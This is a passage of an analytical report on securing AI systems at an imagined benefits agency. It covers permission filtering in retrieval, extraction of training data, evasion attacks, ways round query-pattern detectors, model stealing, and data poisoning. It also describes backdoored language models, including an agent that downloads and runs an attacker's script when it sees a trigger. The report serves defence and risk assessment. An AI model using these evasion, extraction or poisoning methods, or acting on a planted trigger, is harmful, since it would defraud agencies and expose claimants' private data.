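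NIST expects these permissions to change over a model's life. If the agency retrains a classifier every few months, it could give the pipeline credentials for the two days that training takes and then revoke them. The joint guidance recommends disabling privileged accounts after a period of inactivity, and temporary credentials would achieve this without causing the next retraining to fail because the pipeline's account had been disabled. Test systems need the same care, because engineers may want to test on real cases. Under ISM-1420, they can use production data in another environment only if that environment is at least as secure as production.

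Least privilege is harder to apply to the service that builds the assistant's search index, because that service has to read every document. It therefore has access that no caseworker has, and the index contains material from all the documents.

### Searching an index that holds more than the user may see

Suppose the index holds 50,000 documents, each a single passage for simplicity, and the northern caseworker may open 2,000 of them, or 4%. The indexing software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the caseworker asks a question, the software converts the question too, finds the five passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input.

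This search ranks by relevance alone. As *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out, the application chooses this material and not the user, so the application is the place for the access check. Arceo and Narsing write the requirement as a pair of conditions. For a query q, a user u and a document d, the search may return d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match and P is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval software applies the first condition and leaves out the second.

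They measured the effect with three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared one system and had 100 documents each. In each configuration, they sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's material. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was on. Both authors work at Red Hat and were testing their own framework on a small synthetic collection, so the zero result needs independent confirmation. The failures without the check are less surprising, because nothing in the search would have prevented them.

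If a passage's relevance is unrelated to whether the caseworker may see it, an unfiltered search at the benefits agency would return, on average, about 4.8 forbidden passages out of five. A question about her own claimant would return fewer, because that claimant's papers should rank highly. A general question, such as how colleagues treat irregular earnings, would draw on files from across the agency. The table compares three ways of dealing with this.

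| Method | Documents searched | Forbidden passages in the model's input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | 2,000 | None, if labels are correct | Some indexes search badly under a filter |
| Filter after retrieval | 50,000 | None, if labels are correct and the filter works | Few permitted documents among the candidates |
| Tell the model to withhold | 50,000 | Four or five out of five | The model may reveal them |

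#### Filtering before retrieval

Here the software first works out which documents the caseworker may open, then searches only those. All five results are permitted, and they should be the best five of the 2,000.

Large indexes save time by searching approximately, typically moving from one passage to others with similar numerical representations. If a permission filter excludes 96% of the passages, the search may stop before it reaches the best permitted match. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research in which such filters disrupted the accuracy that approximate indexes are designed to provide. For a user permitted to see only 2,000 documents, the agency can avoid the problem by comparing the query with each one. Searches for a manager entitled to 40,000 would need an index built to handle filters.

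#### Filtering after retrieval

Filtering documents after the search is easier to add to an existing system. The pipeline fetches candidate documents, checks the user's right to each one and passes on only those the user is allowed to see. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation project, describes this as the most common approach and says it works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates.

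Filtering after the search works less well when users may see only a small part of the index. Suppose the northern caseworker may see 4% of the documents and the software fetches 25 candidates to keep five. She can expect one permitted document among them, and about 36% of the time she would get none. She would need 125 candidates to expect five. Arceo and Narsing measured this loss in tests that also fetched five times as many candidates as needed. The share of the right documents that reached the top five was 100% in an index of 100 passages, 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the assistant would have had almost nothing to work with. Databases that applied the filter during the search kept the share at 100% at every size.

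Filtering after retrieval is also less secure, because the application has already received forbidden text by the time the filter runs. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared a filter in the application with one inside the database engine. A bug in the application's filter leaked another customer's data in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), while the database filter leaked nothing. Two leaks from one bug can't establish a general rate, but at 0.2%, an agency whose staff sent 10,000 queries a day would have about 20 leaks a day, and the answers might look normal.

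*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering results after the search as insufficient on its own for regulated data. Its worked example filters during the search, checks the results again afterwards and keeps the most restricted class of data in a separate index. That combination would suit the benefits agency, which could put the addresses of claimants fleeing domestic violence in an index that the ordinary assistant cannot reach, and filter searches of the remaining data. A separate index for every access boundary would be excessive, since each one adds duplicated storage and another set of results to merge.

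#### Telling the model to withhold

The third method puts all five passages into the input, along with an instruction such as "do not reveal information about cases outside the user's district". The instruction does not control access, because the model already has the forbidden text, and the probability that its output includes any of that text varies with the wording of the question. An assessor can predict what an access rule will do in a given case by reading it, but would have to test an instruction by trial and error.

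Some of the best evidence that models are poor judges of access comes from the invented clinic. Thornton and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two settings, an easier job than withholding secrets in conversation. Each model labelled the 105 documents in advance with a sensitivity level and a list of roles allowed to see them, and the software gate then enforced the labels. Nobody tried to trick the models. The researchers compared each model's labels with labels that a person had written.

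The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the exact list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%. Every configuration weakened the policy, causing the gate to wrongly release between 9 and 64 records. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest wrongful releases, but it blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests, which would severely limit the system's usefulness to staff.

The models were also inconsistent. When each one labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote of the five attempts did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 wrongful releases, more than any single attempt did. In a separate test on 214 situations from court cases about American health-privacy law, the most accurate model approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

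The clinic was synthetic and a single annotator wrote the reference labels, so some of the "errors" may be cases where another person would also have disagreed with the label. That does not explain why a model gives different answers to the same question. It probably does so because a document rarely contains the answer. A psychiatric report, for example, is obviously sensitive but does not record which caseworker the agency has assigned to the claimant. Thornton and colleagues suggest that models could draft descriptions of documents while accountable staff approve the access lists, but they have not yet tested this arrangement.

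An output filter does not make the method secure either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that blocked answers sharing short runs of words with the source. The guard eliminated the copying of long passages, but an attacker who adapted to it still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three queries. This was because the model could express the same facts in other words, and a paraphrase that reveals a claimant's new address is just as dangerous as a direct quotation.

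#### Databases and the index itself

Case records in a database need finer checks than documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes three: whether the user may see this person's record, whether the user's role covers this kind of data, and which fields the software must hide. The northern caseworker might be allowed to see a claimant's earnings but not a medical diagnosis in the same record. The checks should run outside the model and before the query runs. They should also run before the assistant offers a choice of names, because asking "Did you mean Maria Lopez of Mill Street?" reveals that Maria Lopez claims benefits.

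The index needs as much protection as the documents, because someone who copies its embeddings can use a trained decoder to recover an approximation of the original text. Liu and colleagues report a study in which encrypting the embeddings reduced a score for overlap between the recovered and original text from 83 to 12. They also describe research showing that deleted entries can remain recoverable until someone rebuilds the index. An agency that removes a claimant's file after a court order should therefore rebuild the index as well as mark the entry as deleted.

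### Models that have learned restricted data

Filtering can protect a document because the document stays outside the model. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on an organisation's own material, puts information from that material into the model's parameters, which have no labels for district or clearance. If the agency fine-tunes its assistant on 30,000 closed cases, any user may be able to extract details from any of them, however carefully the agency filters retrieval. Arceo and Narsing exclude this leak from their guarantee, which covers only text in the model's input.

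The joint guidance describes how researchers in 2023 got ChatGPT to release training data, including personal information, by telling it to repeat one word forever. The attack shows that an AI product can hold recoverable personal data that its ordinary answers do not reveal. It does not establish how often a fine-tuned government assistant would leak data, because it targeted a public chatbot and its original training data.

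One response is to train a separate model for each group of users. Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a shared model, take less computing to train. Software outside the model uses ordinary access controls to load the adapter for the user's group. Each adapter file needs its own protection, because an attacker who steals it may be able to recover information from its training data.

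Separate models suit a few stable groups. With 12 districts and two models, the agency would have to run and update 24 copies instead of two. Even then, every northern caseworker could draw on every northern case. Limiting each caseworker to their assigned cases would require 600 versions, with retraining whenever a case was reassigned.

Another response is to train a single model to respect permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cleanly separating restricted knowledge from a model's general ability as nearly impossible without damaging the model, and proposes steering the model's internal activity while it answers. With either method, the model that holds the restricted knowledge also decides whether to reveal it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect access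 boundaries and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

The remaining choice is to set a common clearance level. The agency can train the model only on material that every user may see, which loses useful examples, or train it on everything and admit only users cleared for all of it, which would exclude most caseworkers. ISM-2103, the Australian rule on getting consent from data owners before training, does not resolve this choice, because an owner can agree to the training without anyone deciding who may see the results.

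It makes sense for the benefits agency to fine-tune its model on published rules and template letters, and to supply case facts through filtered retrieval. When a case moves to another caseworker, changing one assignment is enough to update the next search, whereas a model that had learned the case would need retraining. The fraud classifier does have to learn from real cases, but it returns only a score or a referral, so staff can extract far less from it than from a model that produces free text.

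### What zero-trust architecture adds

Older networks put most of their security at the edge, so a program already inside could often reach other systems with few further checks. In a zero-trust architecture, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network. NIST's standard account, Special Publication 800-207 (2020), requires access to each resource to be decided separately for each session. An enforcement point intercepts the request, and a policy decision point decides whether to allow it based on the person's identity, the condition of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. In January 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to meet specific zero-trust goals by the end of fiscal year 2024.

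In the caseworker's query, this mainly affects the calls between services, which she never sees. The web page must authenticate itself to the model server, and the model server must do the same to the document store. Each should also pass on her identity so that the store can apply her permissions. An intruder who takes over the web page then gets the access of whoever is using it at the time, not the access of the service that built the index. If her laptop shows signs of malware at noon, the policy decision point can also refuse her next query, even though her token is valid until five.

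*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, similarly argues that checking identity before the search is no longer enough, because permission rules can do little to constrain a model once it has the text. It describes a protocol that enforces permissions inside the retrieval process. Thornton and colleagues put their gate in the same place. Their assistant has no credentials of its own, and the gate never reads the wording of the request, so rephrasing a request cannot widen what the gate releases.

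The access check also has to run where the user's software cannot bypass it. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks whether the user's program or the server managed the steps of a query, provided that the program called the checked interface. A tampered program could call an unchecked one. Having the server manage every step prevented this, but added about three seconds per query and roughly halved the number of queries the system could handle under heavy load. The access check itself took only about 19 milliseconds, so an agency could keep it on the server with little delay and reserve the slower arrangement for work where it does not trust the user's device.

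Zero trust helps the agency know who is making a request and limits what an intruder can reach from any one point. It has much less effect on a fraudulent applicant, who needs only the public form. It also does not stop a caseworker with a valid token and a laptop that passes security checks from querying all her own cases in one evening and selling the answers, unless the access policy accounts for the volume of her queries.

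## Evasion and model extraction by permitted users

Access rules let a fraudulent applicant fill in the benefits agency's form like anybody else, and they let a caseworker query the assistant. The agency can still train its classifier to misclassify fewer altered inputs, and change the service around the classifier so that an attacker learns less from each query.

### What counts as a small change

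Researchers define evasion in terms of a change, δ, that the attacker adds to an input x. If f(x) is the class that the model assigns to x, the attack succeeds when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the change to a budget, ε. Without it the definition would be useless, because anyone can get a different answer by sending a completely different input.

Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A digital photograph stores brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is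 enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

These budgets suit photographs, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has changed by eight steps. They don't suit a benefits form. The employer field contains a name, and the difference between a bakery and a building firm can't be measured in steps. Rent and number of children are both numbers, but adding one to the number of children matters much more than adding one to the rent. The size of a change is also a poor measure for text, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a letter, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it.

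A fraudster also has no reason to keep the change small. She can invent the whole application, as long as it is plausible and the claim pays out. A classifier that is robust to every change within ε could still accept it.

To apply this idea to forms, the agency would have to list the changes an applicant could make without losing the payment or failing a document check. If the list covers three fields with ten plausible values each, a fraudulent application has 1,000 versions, and engineers can test them all. Ten such fields give ten billion versions, which is too many to test, so engineers can only search for the worst ones.

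### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L, which is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training does the same on inputs that an attack has already altered. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with writing this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

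where y is the correct label for x and the average runs over the training examples. The software works through the formula from the inside out:

1. For each example, it searches for the δ that raises the loss most. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so it takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest and pulls δ back whenever it exceeds the budget.
2. It updates θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping their original labels.
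3. It repeats the search on the next examples, because alterations that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

A ten-step search makes training take roughly 11 times as much computation. At the benefits agency, the software would alter known fraudulent applications, using only changes on the permitted list, and train the classifier to keep scoring them as fraud.

#### How well it works

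The usual measure of a defence against evasion is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Auto-ART* describes how Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. Many of the published figures were too high by more than ten percentage points.

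RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended image classifiers. In its 2020 listing, an undefended model correctly classified 94.78% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.00% under attack. The best defended model at that time classified 65.87% correctly under attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image datasets under an ℓ∞ budget.

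| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows everything about the best-defended model on the leaderboard can cause errors on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

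Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy exists because the best undefended models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of those matches were approximate. Only two defended models were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

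The protection also weakens when an attacker exceeds the perturbation budget the engineers planned for. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with one common method had robust accuracy of about 47% at a budget of 8/255 and about 11% at 32/255.

Hardening a model that assesses benefits forms will probably also make it less accurate on ordinary cases, though the percentages measured on photographs will not apply. If the agency decides 200,000 applications a year and hardening lowers accuracy by six percentage points, it will misjudge 12,000 more applications a year, and some honest applicants will have to wait for an investigator. The agency should therefore measure accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, using its own cases, before choosing a hardened model.

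#### Hardening that hides the problem

Official advice often recommends hardening without explaining how to do it. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) reviewed 67 publications for the British government and found 45 distinct recommendations, but little information on how to carry them out. It cites 11 publications for "model hardening". Garraghan runs Mindgard, an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though his finding about missing instructions is critical of the field.

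His examples of hardening include gradient masking, which obscures the direction in which an attack should step but leaves the inputs that fool the model in place, so an attacker can look for them another way. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences proposed without proofs. According to *Auto-ART*, even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings. An assessor who finds "model hardening" in a security plan should ask which attacks the agency used to test it, and whether the testers designed any of them specifically against that defence.

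### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can show, within limits, that no successful attack exists, which adversarial training cannot do however good the tests are. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an input, the software makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

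Suppose f gives the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take σ = 0.5, a leading class with probability 0.9 and a runner-up with probability 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28,

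R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

No attacker can change this answer by moving 100 pixels by 16 steps each, because that change has a norm of about 0.63.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Adding δ to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies. With this classifier, the cloud moves straight towards the region where f gives the other answer, and the leading class's probability falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). A change of size 0.4 would reduce it from 90% to about 68%, so the leading class would still have the majority. At 0.64 the probability falls to 50%, and beyond that point the proof no longer applies.

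More noise gives a larger radius only if f can still recognise the noisy copies. In ImageNet tests from 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a model with 44% ordinary accuracy. These results are not comparable with the ImageNet figure in the table, which uses the ℓ∞ norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certified larger radii by adding adversarial training.

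#### What the certificate leaves out

The software cannot calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was wrong. If the model in the worked example had assigned 90,000 of 100,000 copies to the leading class, the software would have used a probability slightly below 0.9 and certified a radius of about 0.63.

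An answer without a certificate takes much less time. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the software abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule with a change just inside the radius, which leaves the leading class barely ahead and forces the software to abstain. If the benefits agency sent every abstention to an investigator, the false claim would not pass unchecked, but a fraud ring could fill the investigators' queue.

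The certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier already scores a fraudulent application as genuine, smoothing certifies that it will still do so after small changes to the application.

Forms raise the same difficulty as before, since noise cannot be meaningfully added to an employer's name. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* covers variants that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, which could suit numerical fields on different scales. It also reports a series of negative results about smoothing. For now, the method would help the benefits agency most with scanned documents and least with the form fields that decide most claims.

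### Controls on the service around the model

Most of the controls in government catalogues leave the model as it is and restrict how people use it.

#### Input validation

The Australian Signals Directorate requires software to validate all input that arrives over the internet or a local network. Developers must write down the validation rules and test them with acceptable and unacceptable examples. The Directorate gives the example of a telephone field that accepts only numerals. NIST lists input validation among the controls it may add to its overlay for predictive AI, but has not yet drafted guidance on applying it to a model.

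Input validation limits what an attacker can submit. The benefits agency can reject an application that lists a job starting before the applicant was born, or a scan in an unexpected file format. It cannot reject a consistent lie, because a false salary in the right range is valid input. Comparing the declared salary with tax records would catch more lies, since the applicant cannot edit those records.

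#### Hiding confidence scores

Australia's control against exposing exact scores (ISM-2085) makes it harder for an attacker to tell which changes help. Suppose an agency refers applications that score above 0.70. An attacker who changes one field and sees her score fall from 0.74 to 0.73 knows that the change helped. If she saw only "refer" both times, she could not tell whether it had.

Attacks that need only the final label get round this. The attacker starts from an input that already receives the answer she wants and moves it gradually towards the input she would like to submit, checking at each step that the answer has not changed. For example, if a yes-or-no decision flips at some income between 0 and 4,096, an attacker who halves the range with each query will find that point to within one unit in 12 queries.

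*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) lists two of these label-only attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, among six commonly used attacks. An interface that displayed "low", "medium" or "high" would appear to comply with ISM-2085, but would give an attacker two boundaries to search for instead of one.

Delay may hinder a public applicant who is probing the model more than hiding the decimal places in its scores does. The applicant learns the agency's decision only when a payment arrives or an investigator calls, perhaps weeks later, so 12 queries could take most of a year. An attacker with access to a caseworker's screen would get the same 12 answers in minutes.

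#### Rate limits and resource limits

A rate limit caps the number of queries that a user can send in a given period. The time an attack takes is

days = queries needed ÷ (daily limit per account × number of accounts).

If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attacker who needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. The limit therefore depends on authentication, because the agency can count queries from two accounts together only if it knows they belong to the same person. Limiting queries by internet address is a poor substitute, since attackers can rent addresses and dozens of honest claimants may share one at a public library.

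The Australian Signals Directorate requires rate limiting for queries to AI models (ISM-2090) but does not specify the limit or what the agency should count. A limit of 100 queries a day would comply, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which one attacker could make within ten days. The benefits agency could instead allow each verified person one open application at a time. An attacker who wanted 1,000 answers at once would then need 1,000 verified identities, so the strength of the limit would depend on how hard those were to obtain.

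Resource limits (ISM-2091) cap the computing a model can use, which keeps one user from slowing the service for everyone or running up a large bill. A search made of 1,000 ordinary forms would probably stay well within these limits.

#### Detecting a search in progress

An attacker searching for a weakness sends many nearly identical inputs, which honest users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the method stores a user's last k queries and measures the average distance between them and the next one. If the distance falls below a threshold, the software flags an attack.

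Chen and colleagues also devised the first way round their own defence, query blinding, in which the attacker applies simple transformations to each query so that consecutive queries look less alike. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced a more damaging attack. The attacker uses the first few queries to learn what the detector counts as similar, then chooses queries that fall just outside that limit but still advance the attack. Versions of all six attacks adapted in this way beat four detectors and did much better than query blinding.

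Defenders have responded with new detectors. *AdvQDet* (2024) acknowledges that the 2023 attack bypassed earlier designs and presents a new one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the same adaptive attack still succeeds against its detector, but only by adding so much noise that the image is useless to an attacker. The detector's designers ran that test themselves, and a stronger attack may follow, as one did before. Their argument is also weaker for forms, because a large change to a benefits application goes unnoticed as long as the new version is believable.

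Better engineering can improve these detectors only up to a limit. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of them. A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. The benefits agency would receive many similar applications from honest users, such as neighbours in one housing block or a welfare adviser who completes forms for 50 clients. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 applications a year, staff would face about 2,000 false alarms. Even if the detector also caught all of 200 attack queries, only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

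Government requirements for this kind of monitoring are vague. NIST's draft guidance on real-time monitoring covers evasion and extraction but does not mention comparing queries with one another. The Australian control (ISM-2089) covers anomalies in a model's performance metrics. A successful evasion campaign might not cause any anomalies, because the agency records each missed fraud as a genuine claim, so the classifier appears correct.

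### Copying a model through its interface

Rate limits and query detectors do not affect an attacker who tests her applications on a copy of the classifier, and making the copy can take surprisingly few queries. A simple model might multiply each of 20 numerical fields by a weight, add a constant and convert the total into a probability by a known formula. Such a model has 21 unknown values, and each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it. That number would pass any reasonable rate limit, although the Australian Signals Directorate writes that attacks which clone a model's behaviour depend on "unbounded consumption". Hiding the exact score protects a model this simple far more than a rate limit does.

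In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted on BigML's and Amazon's commercial services with almost perfect fidelity. They also found that harmful extraction was still possible without confidence scores, although it took more queries.

Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has shown a way to recover a whole one by querying it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. They exploited an interface that reported the probabilities of possible next words and let users raise or lower the chance of particular words. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Any paying customer could call the functions used in the attack, so the companies had to restrict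 what customers could do as well as who could log in.

NIST proposes in its draft that organisations test whether users can extract information about a deployed model or its training data, and that they test sensitive models and critical systems more often. For this test, the benefits agency could give an engineer an ordinary caseworker's account and a fixed number of queries, and ask her to build the best copy of the classifier she can. The agency could then count how many applications designed to evade the copy also evade the real classifier.

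### Which controls carry a guarantee

Several of these controls provide guarantees, but these seldom establish whether a false claim will get through, which is what an agency most wants to know.

| Control | What it costs the attacker | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A longer search or a larger change | Nothing; robust accuracy holds only for the attacks in the test |
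| Randomised smoothing | A change larger than the certified radius | The answer stays the same within that radius, with a small stated chance of error |
| Testing every listed change | A change that is not on the list | The decision on that application holds for every change on the list |
| Input validation | Some choice of inputs | Inputs that break a written rule do not reach the model |
| Hiding exact scores | More queries | Nothing about whether the attack succeeds |
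| Rate limits | More time or more accounts | A maximum number of queries per account |
| Resource limits | Little, if the inputs are ordinary | A maximum use of computing |
| Query-pattern detection | Effort to disguise or spread out queries | Nothing |

The benefits agency can get a more useful guarantee without changing the classifier by sending a random 2% of low-scoring applications to an investigator. If a ring submits 100 false claims and all of them receive low scores, there is only a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that no investigator looks at any of them. This figure is the same however clever the evasion is, as long as the selection is truly random and applicants cannot influence it. Catching the fraud still depends on investigators recognising a false claim when they see one. The random sample also lets the agency estimate how much fraud its classifier misses, which it could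 not learn from the performance metrics alone.

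## Poisoned data and tampered models

A fraud ring that can influence what the classifier learns can make the next version misjudge the ring's inputs, so it doesn't have to search for ones that fool the classifier. The bought language model carries a similar risk because it comes with whatever it learned from its supplier's training data.

### From outside source to production

A supplier trained the benefits agency's language model mostly on text from the public web, and the agency fine-tunes it on published rules and template letters. The table covers this model and the fraud classifier.

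| Stage | At the benefits agency | How an attacker could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | The supplier's web text; past applications | Plant web pages; submit misleading applications |
| Labels | Investigators' verdicts | Edit verdicts, or bribe an investigator |
| Downloaded weights | The language model's file | Swap or alter the file, or corrupt it before release |
| Fine-tuning | Rules and template letters | Slip in a few bad examples, perhaps through a contractor |
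| User feedback | Caseworkers' ratings of summaries, if the agency trains on them | Rate bad summaries highly from a staff account |
| Updates | New versions from the supplier; each retraining | Tamper with a version that skips the original checks |

Outsiders can reach the web text most easily. In May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand describe two methods. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired web domain that a published dataset still points to and puts new content there, so later users download something the curators never saw. Buying enough domains often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost as little as $60. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the edit enters the published copy before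 anyone can reverse it. The agencies cite an analysis that found attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

An attacker may not need to own or edit a web page to poison pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that attackers can also do this through public discussion areas on other people's websites. Because developers filter the data they collect, the paper proposes a method for estimating how much planted text would survive.

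### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that sets it off, such as an odd phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if that assumption held.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models, covering every size, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice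 as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

They then compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

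The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

A hundredfold increase in clean data barely helped against this kind of backdoor. That weakens the six agencies' suggestion, in the 2025 guidance, to add clean data to "outnumber" a small set of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Adding clean data may work better against poisoning without a trigger, because the clean examples then directly contradict the poisoned ones.

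The study has limits that matter to an agency. Writing gibberish and switching from English to German, which the researchers tested on another model, are both simple behaviours. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

#### A backdoor that survives clean training

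In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model in three stages on clean data to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the planted behaviour was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

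The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. Before the later training, the largest averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and its clean equivalent averaged 58.3%. An agency that tested only how well such a model worked would not detect the poisoning.

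The success rate depended heavily on the style of the poisoned text. Example conversations showing the bad behaviour produced a rate of only 3.2% in the largest model, while documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a technical note or a code-change record, produced 92.7%. These documents are also harder to filter out because they read like ordinary prose.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the 250 in the earlier study, since 0.1% of this corpus is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the largest model then issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run.

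Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that, after clean-up training, one simple type of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more. The two studies used different backdoors and different methods of planting them, so an agency cannot assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model it has bought.

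### Checking what arrives

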